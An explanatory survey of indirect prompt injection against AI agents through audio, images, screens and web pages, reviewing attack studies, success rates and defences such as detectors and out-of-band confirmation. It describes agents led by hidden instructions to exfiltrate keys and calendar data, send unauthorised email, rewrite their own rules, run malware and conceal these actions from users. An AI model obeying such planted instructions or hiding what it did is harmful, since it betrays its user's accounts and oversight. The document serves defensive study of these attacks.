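# Out-of-band verification for AI agents that meet instructions hidden in images, sound, video and web pages

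## How content that an agent reads, watches or hears becomes a command

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching files, sending email, filling in web forms and paying bills. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a structured request for one action and its arguments (for an email, the recipient, subject and body). Ordinary software then carries out the request. Some agents have a few narrow tools, while others operate a whole browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas views web pages, then clicks and types much as a person would. In both cases, the agent acts with its user's authority and has access to the user's accounts.

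Much of what an agent takes in comes from someone other than the user. Web pages, incoming mail, shared documents, photographs, recordings and videos are all untrusted content, even when they look harmless. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places an instruction in such content and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. Banks and companies have long faced a similar problem with forged payment requests, and one of their remedies is out-of-band verification. Before acting on a request, they confirm it through a different channel from the one it arrived on. Whether this can work for agents depends first on how the attack works.

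### From a request to an email

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the recording of a meeting they missed. The software around the model puts this request into the model's input, along with a list of available tools, including one that sends email. The agent calls a tool to fetch the recording, which is added to the same input as a transcript or a numerical encoding of the sound. Forty minutes into the recording, a voice asks whoever is processing it to email the latest budget file to an outside address.

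The model now produces its next output from everything in the input. That output may be the summary, or it may be a tool call that emails the budget to an outside address. The mail software confirms that the call is well formed and that the agent is signed in, then sends the message. The user then receives an accurate summary of the meeting and has no particular reason to check the sent folder.

Attacks of this kind can work without a stolen password or a software malfunction, and they have been demonstrated on real products. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security researcher Michael Bargury, in which the user asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting and a shared document contained 300 words of instructions in tiny white type. The instructions told the model to look for access keys in the user's Google Drive and send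 them to an outside server. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports another case, which OpenAI produced with its own automated attacker. The agent was going through an inbox to write an out-of-office reply when it read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

### One stream for instructions and data

The mail software could not identify whose idea the email was, and the model could hardly do so either. A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. That sequence includes the developer's rules, the user's request and the fetched recording. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give more weight to the user's part, but the labels are also tokens, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that can fail. David C writes in *Prompt injection is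 not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

The title of that post refers to a comparison security engineers often make with attacks on SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A careless website builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a form can make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the command with empty slots, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the slots, so it treats that text only as a value. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this works because SQL has a grammar. A parser can therefore identify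 exactly which characters are command and which are data. English has no such test, because "please forward the file" is the same string of words whether the user types it or a stranger speaks it on a recording.

Old telephone networks had this problem too, because they sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who could reproduce the tones could control the network. The industry eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Narisetty and colleagues mention this only as an analogy, and it is limited because an agent often has to act on what it reads, while a telephone exchange never needs to act on what callers say to each other. A user who says "pay the attached invoice" wants the agent to take the amount and account number from the invoice.

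### Origins, and the difference from jailbreaking

Before 2023, work on malicious prompts mostly assumed that the person typing was the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where the model is likely to retrieve it, without using the system directly. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, and found that instructions on a web page could influence the chatbot in the browser's sidebar even when the text was invisible to the person viewing the page. They also expected that models able to see images would give attackers another way to deliver instructions.

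Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) followed within months with attacks that used images and sounds, described in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. The models they attacked have an encoder, which turns a picture or a sound into the same kind of numbers that represent words. These numbers join the text in one input, so a picture can influence the model just as text can. By altering pixels or sound samples, the researchers made a model produce text they chose, or follow their instruction for the rest of the conversation, while it still answered questions about the picture.

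These were modest proofs of concept. The researchers had full access to the internals of two small open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, and reported examples without success rates. Neither chatbot had tools, so the attacks produced a phishing message in the chat window or a chatbot that talked like a pirate. Writing the instruction on the image or speaking it in the audio did not work on either model.

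The same researchers distinguished their attack from jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to do something its developer forbids, such as explaining how to make a weapon. In an indirect injection, the user is honest and is usually the victim. This difference matters for any scheme that relies on confirmation. Asking a jailbreaker to confirm a request would be pointless, but the victim of an injection knows what they wanted, which the agent does not.

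### Why filters and training give no guarantee

Researchers measure these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent followed the injected instruction. The rate depends on both the attack and the defence, so a low rate can mean a strong defence or a weak attacker. Many published tests use a fixed attack, a list of malicious texts written before the defence existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the particular model or defence by trying a wording, looking at the response, keeping what helped and trying again.

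How much this matters became clear in October 2025. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero, and attacked them adaptively. Most fell at rates above 90%. (Two of the twelve mainly address jailbreaks; the tests of the other ten used injections.) The defences included the main approaches in use:

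- Some change the prompt, for example by marking off the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted content. Against a fixed set of attacks, success was as low as 1%. Against adaptive ones it was above 95%.
- Others train the model on examples of attacks. One such model, MetaSecAlign, had a reported rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark of agent tasks, and an adaptive search raised it to 96%.
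- Filters are separate models that screen the input. Three of the four went down at above 90%, and the fourth, PIGuard, at 71%.
- MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether the same tool calls appear. It let through 76% of attacks from a search that knew nothing about the defence and 95% from one that did.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On the subset of cases where they compared people with the automated search, it succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

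These conditions favour the attacker. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests the attacking program could see the filter's confidence score, which a stranger planting text on a web page normally could not. The benchmarks also differ, so the results cannot be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks with few resources. But an input that passes a filter may still be malicious. Many of the successful injections read like routine office business, such as a company policy about logging calendar changes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a good deal of real mail. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) also notes that the filters in practical use work on text, and it treats the image itself as unexamined.

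An attacker can also keep trying. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of success rates for "prompt-injection style attacks". Willison (2025) describes the chart in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Against Opus 4.5, an attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Opus 4.5 did best of the models on the chart. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate reached 92.0% with a hundred attempts.

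If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred more than 99% of the time. The measured rate rises more slowly, which suggests that some scenarios resist almost everything while others fail quickly. The figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. It is a demanding test because Gray Swan picked attacks that had already worked on several models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). The benchmark covers direct attacks and jailbreaks as well as indirect injection, so 63.0% is not a safe estimate for hidden instructions alone. Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly attribute the figures to coding environments. The separate coding test gave success rates of 0.3% to 0.7% at one attempt and 10.0% to 17.5% at two hundred, depending on whether the model reasoned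 at length before answering. Success rates differed widely between the two tests, but rose with repeated attempts in both.

Those are late-2025 results, and newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 had let through no attacks in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in the company's own software. In a more general Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts. But a true success rate of around 2% could still produce zero successes in 129 scenarios, and one text on a popular page can reach a very large number of agents.

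### The argument that agents may always be open to injection

OpenAI doubts that progress of this kind can close the gap completely. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). David C reaches a similar view and suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged assistant that outsiders can talk into using its privileges for them. He advises limiting what the deputy can do with fixed checks outside the model.

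*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) gives the most explicit version of the argument. It starts with an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval isn't suspicious in itself, and the agent should go ahead if it is true. If it is false, the same sentence is the attack. Detecting instructions hidden in data doesn't help, because the agent can't check whether the approval is real.

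Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the action is appropriate, and in the other, an attacker has faked the same appearance. Because the agent sees the same thing in both, it acts with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore wrongly acts in the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses in the honest case with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. Making the agent more cautious lowers the first rate but raises the second by the same amount.

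The argument depends on such a pair of situations existing. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that the theorem does not prove this for every deployment. Whether a pair exists depends on what the attacker can fake and what the agent can verify. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents gain autonomy, which seems plausible but is a forecast and not part of the proof.

Their experiments do show that the ambiguity is easy to produce today. They gave two of Meta's injection filters 8,400 emails, half of which claimed an authorisation that the user had never given. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. In another test, an attacking model rewrote its emails over several rounds until an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a message without permission. This succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the emails before rewriting. However,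 the assistant had no way to confirm anything with the user, because its instructions told it not to ask before sending.

Very little in the proof is specific to language models. A human assistant who had only the refund email would be in the same position, and a sensible one would phone the head of department. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that if a trusted verifier correctly tells the agent whether the action is appropriate, the two situations no longer look alike and the theorem no longer applies. The possible sources of such evidence they list include cryptographic proof of who sent a message, outside records and consulting the user, but they add that each covers only some of the contexts an attacker could invent. Their proof therefore limits only what can be decided from the content alone.

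## Evidence on instructions hidden in sound

Sound may be easier to check than a web page, because the user is often there to hear it. Someone who plays a recording to an assistant, or talks to one in a café, hears much the same sound as the assistant does and could object if a stranger's voice gave an order. This outside evidence would take little effort to collect, but its value depends on how much people can make out in the sounds that steer these models.

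Attacks on voice assistants are older than AI agents. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) traces disguised and imperceptible commands to speech systems back to 2016. Those systems turned speech into text and matched it to simple commands. Many newer agents run on a large audio-language model, which takes in the sound directly. This cuts delay and preserves things a transcript would lose, such as background sounds. But because the model doesn't need a transcript, a filter that screens text may have nothing to check.

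### Instructions read aloud

The simplest attack is to speak the instruction in an ordinary voice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues could not get this to work on the small models of 2023. It works on some newer ones, though less often than the same words in writing. *Render Before Reading* (2026) converted a fixed set of written injections to synthetic speech. On OpenAI's GPT-Audio mini, the attack success rate was 27.3% for text and 1.3% for speech. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, it was 50.5% for text and 15.8% for speech. The trusted instructions stayed in writing, which may have helped the models distinguish them from the spoken injections.

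Nobody had adjusted these injections for sound, and anyone in earshot would have understood them. Two larger studies from 2026 drop both restrictions.

### Altered recordings

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested an attack they call AudioHijack, which uses recordings that carry an instruction meant to go unnoticed by listeners. The attacker can alter a recording before it reaches the model, but cannot see or change what the user asks about it. The same recording therefore has to work whether the user wants a meeting transcribed or a piece of music identified.

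The attacker also needs the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. These are hard to get if a company runs the model only on its own servers, but anyone can download the weights of many audio models, including the 13 in the study. Those 13 were fairly small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

For each behaviour they wanted to cause, the researchers prepared a 15-second clip and tested it with 100 user requests not used in preparing it. Five of the six kinds of misbehaviour involved no tools: the model claimed it could not hear the audio, refused the user's request, stated something false, gave out a phishing link or took on another identity. Over 13,000 trials, the average success rate for these ranged from 84% to 94%, as judged by three other language models. The exception was SpeechGPT, where the rates were 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the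 model's coarse encoding of sound, which uses only 1,000 distinct audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in similar models. If they are right, SpeechGPT resisted the attacks because of a technical limitation, not a safeguard.

The sixth kind of misbehaviour was tool misuse, which they tested on the three models that could use tools. Each model had tools for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending email. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the right tool, in the correct format and with the attacker's arguments. The average success rate across the three models was 96% for one version of the web search and 79% for the hardest task, which was to read the user's calendar and then email the entries to someone else. They report the same range, 79% to 96%, for all six kinds of misbehaviour.

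The effect weakened in longer recordings. On Gemma-3n, the smallest model, a 15-second altered passage in a one-minute recording made the model respond that it could not hear the audio in 97% of trials. The rate fell to 58% in a ten-minute recording, but lengthening the passage to 30 seconds raised it to 89%. The researchers did not repeat this test with tools. Their hardware could not handle longer recordings, so they did not measure the effect of an instruction forty minutes into a meeting.

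They also tried the attack on three commercial voice agents through the companies' developer APIs. Attacks aimed at tool misuse succeeded 58% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini and 41% on the larger Voxtral-Small. For the first two, the researchers had prepared the clips on a downloadable version of the same model. For Voxtral-Small, they reused the clips from Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. An attacker who lacks the target's weights can therefore sometimes use those of a closely related model.

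The researchers sent only clips that had already worked on the downloadable models, so these rates are presumably higher than they would be for untested clips. Chen and colleagues also say that the attack still transfers poorly between unrelated families of models. They reported the weaknesses to both companies.

### A model that asked before sending

The attack on the calendar task succeeded 79% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between models, from 95% on Ultravox-v5 and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal to 59% on Voxtral-Mini. Chen and colleagues found that in the failed attempts, Voxtral-Mini frequently asked the user for confirmation before calling the email tool. These attempts counted as failures because the email was not sent.

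The attacker's text appeared in Voxtral-Mini's output in 89% of trials, so the recording nearly always influenced the model, but the model called the tools in only 63% of trials. Of those calls, 97% had the correct format, and 96% of the correctly formatted calls ran with the attacker's arguments. Almost all of the protection came from the pause before the action, and the model was no better at recognising that the instruction was false.

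This is only modestly encouraging for confirmation. The pause was a tendency of one small model and no software enforced it, so the email still went out in most trials. The test also ended when the model asked its question, with no user to answer, so the 59% figure is accurate only if every user would have said no. A real user would have had to decide based on a question worded by the same model that the recording had just taken over.

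### Sound played while the user is speaking

AudioHijack works only if the model is given a recording to process. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied an attack in which a stranger plays sound near the device while the user is talking to it. The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals, cannot time the sound exactly, and must be close enough for the microphone to pick it up.

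Liu and colleagues built AudioAgentSecurity, a benchmark of 2,160 audio samples across eight everyday scenarios, such as controlling a smart home or managing money. Each sample combines a user's spoken request with one of ten kinds of attacking sound. They tested 11 models with simulated tools and logged the tool calls each model requested. Another model, Qwen-Max, helped judge whether those calls followed the user or the attacker. The researchers acknowledge that such a judge can be biased.

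The attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time on average. The success rate was highest on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 69.1%, and lowest on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 27.0%. Flash-Lite's lower rate does not mean its design is safer, because even without an attack it completed only 42% of users' requests, while Gemini 3 Pro completed 93%. Flash-Lite probably missed many of the attacker's instructions for the same reason that it missed the user's. If so, models that are better at understanding audio will be both more useful and easier to attack, unless developers also find a way for them to distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's.

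The attacks also reduced the share of users' own requests that the agent completed, from 76% to 25% across the 11 models. Users would therefore often find that the agent had not done what they asked. This could warn them of a problem, but only after the attacker's action had gone through.

Liu and colleagues point out that simulated tool calls do not prove that a product would do the same, so they also tested the attack in physical settings. The average success rate was 69% with the loudspeaker half a metre directly in front of the device and 28% with it at a right angle to the device. In one demonstration, a user asked the Doubao AI Smartphone, which is already on sale and has a built-in voice agent, about the weather and a travel route. The phone started sharing the user's live location and texted the link to the attacker's phone.

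### What the people present notice

Liu and colleagues then tested what users could hear. They recruited 20 volunteers from their own laboratory, aged 20 to 40 and with normal hearing, and had each ask the Doubao phone to check the weather and plan a route. Over 600 trials, the volunteers did not know when an attack would come or what form it would take. The researchers recorded separately whether a volunteer noticed anything odd and whether they understood the instruction hidden in the sound.

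The answers depended on the kind of sound. The table lists them next to the benchmark's success rates, with and without a detector that the researchers built to compare voices. Each percentage is an average over the kinds of sound in its group.

| What a person would hear | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with the detector | What the volunteers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 18% | Few noticed or understood anything |
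| Noise | 34% | 7% | Many noticed something odd |
| Speech that is hard to follow, such as a foreign language | 57% | 23% | Some noticed a voice but did not understand the command |

The average for noise combines results ranging from 6% for the least effective kind to 76% for the most effective. The inaudible sounds reached around 60% on the real phone, somewhat less than in the benchmark.

The difference between noticing a sound and understanding it matters most for verification. A user who hears a burst of noise on a busy street, or a few words in a language they do not speak, has little reason to connect it with their phone. Even a suspicious user does not know which action to look for. Twenty young laboratory volunteers are too few to estimate how often people in general would catch these attacks, but they are enough to show that a user can be present, attentive and able to hear well,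 and still be unaware of what the agent has been told.

There is no comparable evidence for AudioHijack. Chen and colleagues call their recordings imperceptible, but they relied on acoustic measurements and did not test human listeners. Their altered speech scored 3.16 on a standard measure of speech quality that runs to about 4.5. Two older methods scored 1.18 and 2.23 in their tests, so this is an improvement, but a careful listener might still notice something. Whether a listener would notice may matter little in practice, since people often give a recording to an agent because they do not want to listen to it.

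Another kind of attack adds no sound to the audio, so a bystander who hears every word correctly still can't detect it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) tested speech models that an attacker had tampered with in advance. When one chosen person speaks, the model adds an instruction to the transcript that the person never said. The researchers chose the actor Judi Dench as the target and passed the transcripts to agents in a simulated banking task, as if they were the user's own messages. With transcripts from one of the two speech models, GPT-4o made the harmful transfer in 94.8% of the cases where the added instruction was present. The rates for three Claude models ranged from 48.9% to 76.0%. This threat differs from hiding an instruction in content because the attacker has to corrupt the speech model.

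### Defences tested on sound

Software might still detect attacks that people cannot hear. Chen and colleagues adapted several defences from text, and the simpler ones did badly. A warning in the prompt, with examples of injected audio, lowered the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, even though the researchers had not adjusted the recordings to get past it. Asking the model to check its own response against the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. This check was better at spotting openly malicious responses, but it almost never caught cases where the model refused a request or claimed not to hear.

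A more promising detector measured the model's attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. Altered recordings drew attention away from the user's request in a recognisable way. The detector caught 93% of them, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers designed new recordings to evade it, it caught 69%, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues weakened text defences more, so the detector performed comparatively well. But it still missed nearly a third of the new recordings, and running it requires access to the model's internals.

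The detector in the table, from Liu and colleagues, works on the sound before it reaches the agent. It separates the mixed sound into two tracks, then checks whether the second contains a different speaker and meaningful words. If it finds both, it blocks the input. It caught up to 96% of samples of the best-detected kind of attack. With the detector running, however, one of the inaudible attacks still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 82%, and foreign speech succeeded 29% of the time.

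The detector relies on the attacker sounding different from the user. Liu and colleagues say it can be less reliable if an attacker replays the user's voice or uses a good clone of it, and they leave tests of such attackers to future work. The detector also isn't much help with a recorded meeting, where several people are supposed to be speaking.

Other people's voices also set it off when there is no attack. The researchers played 200 harmless requests against background noise from each of six places. The false alarm rate was at most 1.5% at a station, in street traffic, on a bus and in a park, but it rose to 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room where several people were talking. Liu and colleagues suggest that after an alarm the agent should ask the user whether they gave the command, which they consider a real drawback for usability. In that meeting room, the agent would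 question about one in three legitimate requests. If it asked aloud, the user's answer would come through the same microphone that the attacker can reach.

### Voice models of late 2026

The two main studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and voice products have changed since then. In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, which can listen and speak at the same time and passes more complex work to other models. OpenAI opened it to outside developers in September and said in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* that it can delegate actions to the models and tools it is paired with. Its successor, GPT-Live-1.1, became available to developers on November 19, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*, 2026).

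None of the attack studies described here tested either model. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the July release, lists "audio-specific perturbations" among the things its testers tried. But its results concern unsafe responses to users, and it gives no success rate for instructions that a third party placed in the sound.

According to the card, GPT-Live's voice model has few tools of its own, and delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that carries it out. This division of labour could help, because a strong text model may well refuse an obviously harmful task. It could also hurt, because if the voice model mistakes a stranger's instruction for part of the user's request and passes it on in writing, the text model may have no sign that a second voice was involved. The agents in *You Are the Trigger* were in a similar position, and they often made the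 transfer because the false instruction reached them as the user's own words.

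## Evidence on instructions hidden in images, pages, screens and video

Many instructions that attackers put in pictures and web pages are easier to spot than those hidden in sound, because they are ordinary, visible text. But most of the tests below assume that nobody is watching, so whether anyone notices an attack depends on what the agent does and what it tells the user afterwards.

### Pictures

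Early agents mostly did not obey instructions written in images, although a model that can read a scanned form could in principle obey an order written on it. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that malicious instructions placed only in an image largely failed, and that attacks worked better when they also changed the agent's text input.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, found that earlier attack methods were still weak against newer models, and then built a stronger one. They gave six models a document image and an ordinary question about it. The attacker controlled only the image. In 100 tests, the attacker tried to extract a private fact about an invented user. The fact was in the model's standing instructions, along with an instruction not to reveal it. In another 100, the attacker tried to trigger a particular tool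 call, although the model had instructions to use the tool only if the user's request required it. A tool-call attempt counted as a success only if the model named the right tool with the right arguments, in the format that would make software run it.

Three of the earlier methods use open models to alter pixels, in the hope that the altered image will also work on a closed model. Two of these never succeeded, and the third had a success rate of at most 10%. AudioHijack's recordings transferred better, though mainly between closely related models. Writing a plain instruction on the image had a success rate of at most 18% on the commercial models.

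In the new adaptive attack, another model revises the text on the image based on the target's responses, for up to 1,600 tries per goal.

| Model | Tool call: plain instruction | Tool call: new method, one try | Tool call: new method, adaptive | Private fact: new method, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 85% | 99% |
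| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 24% | 78% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open weights) | 0% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B (open weights) | 1% | 29% | 85% | 82% |

The adaptive figures are the share of goals the attacker reached at least once. On Opus 4.7, the attacker reached 47 of the 100 goals within 1,600 tries, while a single try worked 4% of the time. Repeated tries therefore account for nearly all of the attack's success against the two most resistant models.

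An attacker who can't practise on the target model may still succeed by practising on another. Images prepared on Opus 4.7 worked 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about half as often as images prepared on those models. An attacker may also not know what the user will ask. When the researchers moved the text to a different picture with a different question, it still worked 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

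The models differed in how visible the text had to be for the attack to work. When the researchers faded it almost completely into the page, the success rate fell to zero on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still made the attacker's tool call 77% of the time. A person could probably have read the instruction in the images that worked on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, although the study did not include human viewers.

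Simple defences helped some models more than others. An extra rule against tool calls the user had not requested cut the rate from 47% to 8% on Opus 4.7 but only to 46% on GPT-5.5. The most consistent defence used a separate model to extract the text from the image and labelled that text as untrusted. With this defence, the rates were 21% on GPT-5.5, 6% on Opus 4.7 and 5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers did not adapt their attack to any of these defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

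They also tested OpenClaw, an assistant that people can connect to chat services such as Discord. Its standing instructions include a warning against obeying outsiders. In a simulated version, an outsider's text messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the outsider also sent an image, the rates were 90% and 100%, respectively. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also posted nothing that might alert people in the channel.

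The researchers then sent one message and one image to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent rewrote a file that holds its standing instructions. A later message got it to download and run a malicious program without the usual security prompts. This matters for any confirmation scheme because the image had changed the agent's rules about when to ask.

The study only tested images that arrived as part of the user's message. Many agents receive screenshots and files as tool output, and developers train models to give tool output less authority. Chen, Tsai and colleagues expect their attack to be weaker in tool output but did not test this.

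### Web pages and whole screens

An agent that operates a browser or a computer encounters other people's content at almost every step. For *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service, and placed malicious instructions where an outsider could put them, such as in an advertisement or a message. The attacker did not need to break into any site or know what the user had asked for.

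They tested eight agents on 306 cases. Depending on the platform, attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents that control a whole computer and up to 100% against agents confined to a browser. Whether the agent met the instruction early or late in its task made little difference. Agents were more likely to comply when the malicious task resembled the user's own, which is also when a person would find it hardest to recognise.

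These agents date from early 2025. Chen, Tsai and colleagues followed the VPI-Bench style when they wrote plain instructions in their test, and this method had a success rate of 0% against Opus 4.7 and 9% against GPT-5.5. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but attacks that worked on some agents in 2025 seem to achieve little against leading models a year later.

#### A public competition

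*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, which still looks complete.

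Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average rate was 3.1% when the agent worked through screenshots, compared with 2.5% for coding and 4.8% for other tool use. The screenshot rate was 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 1.1% for Opus 4.5. Even so, Opus 4.5 did worse with screenshots than with tool use, where its rate was 0.6%.

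Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates also average over beginners, experts and exploratory attempts, so a skilled attacker could exceed them. The number of successes kept rising roughly in step with the number of attempts. By the end, participants had succeeded against even Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

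The researchers also replayed successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read a page therefore does best to develop attacks against a strong one.

#### Agents that work in a terminal

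*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long software tasks, with malicious instructions in the files and program output that the agent read. The test used only text, with no screenshots. Across 26,220 runs without defences, a model acting as judge found that 19.6% of attacks had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Automatic checks for concrete traces, such as a stolen file, gave a rate of 15.4%.

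Such an attack can go unnoticed. The attack succeeded in 26.3% of GPT-5's runs, and the model often treated the injected instruction as one more step that the job required. GPT-5 also finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who judged the agent by its results would usually have been satisfied.

The software around the model made a large difference. The main tests used a simple research program that lets the model run one command at a time. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, 102 (22.4%) worked again. Rates from research software may overstate the risk in finished products. But the replayed attacks had not been adjusted to those products, so the drop does not show how well the products would resist a new attack.

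#### Forged messages on the screen

*MMA-SafetyBench* covers the widest range of visual material. For this benchmark, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted forged warnings, permission requests and notices into 1,083 recorded tasks and tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. They fixed every forgery in advance, so none was adapted to a particular model.

The agents' default instructions favoured the attacker. Those for desktop tasks, for example, told the agent to trust prompts on the screen and not to pause for a person to verify them. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with neutral instructions not to give such messages priority over the user's task. In another version, they added a rule to refuse malicious or illegal activity. The table gives average success rates across the nine models, calculated from the researchers' results.

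| Material | Default instructions | Neutral instructions | Added safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 43% | 38% | 13% |
| Documents | 49% | 45% | 14% |
| Phone screens | 51% | 46% | 15% |
| Desktop screens | 64% | 59% | 30% |
| Video | 69% | 64% | 26% |

Neutral instructions made little difference, so the default wording does not explain most of the failures. The safety rule helped much more, but desktop agents still clicked where the attacker wanted in nearly a third of cases.

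For web, phone and desktop tasks, an attack counted as successful if the model chose to click inside the forged button. No software carried out the click, and the researchers did not check for harm. This measure can make a model look safe because it clicks inaccurately. In one case, the model stated that it would press the forged button to authorise access, but chose a point outside it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet hit the attacker's target in 43% of desktop cases. The figure was 79% when Cui and colleagues also counted cases in which it accepted the false instruction or abandoned the user's task.

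### Recent models and their system cards

The best recent result comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the firm prepared 72 scenarios, each with an attack that would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. It ran each scenario ten times per model in the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in July 2026.

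None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when an automated approver checked their actions. Without the approver, the average success rate across Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own automated reviewer and 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and no reviewer.

Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer. The test left out the safeguards that both companies build into their own browser extensions. Ten tries at one scenario are not independent, so if the 72 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be consistent with a weakness in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

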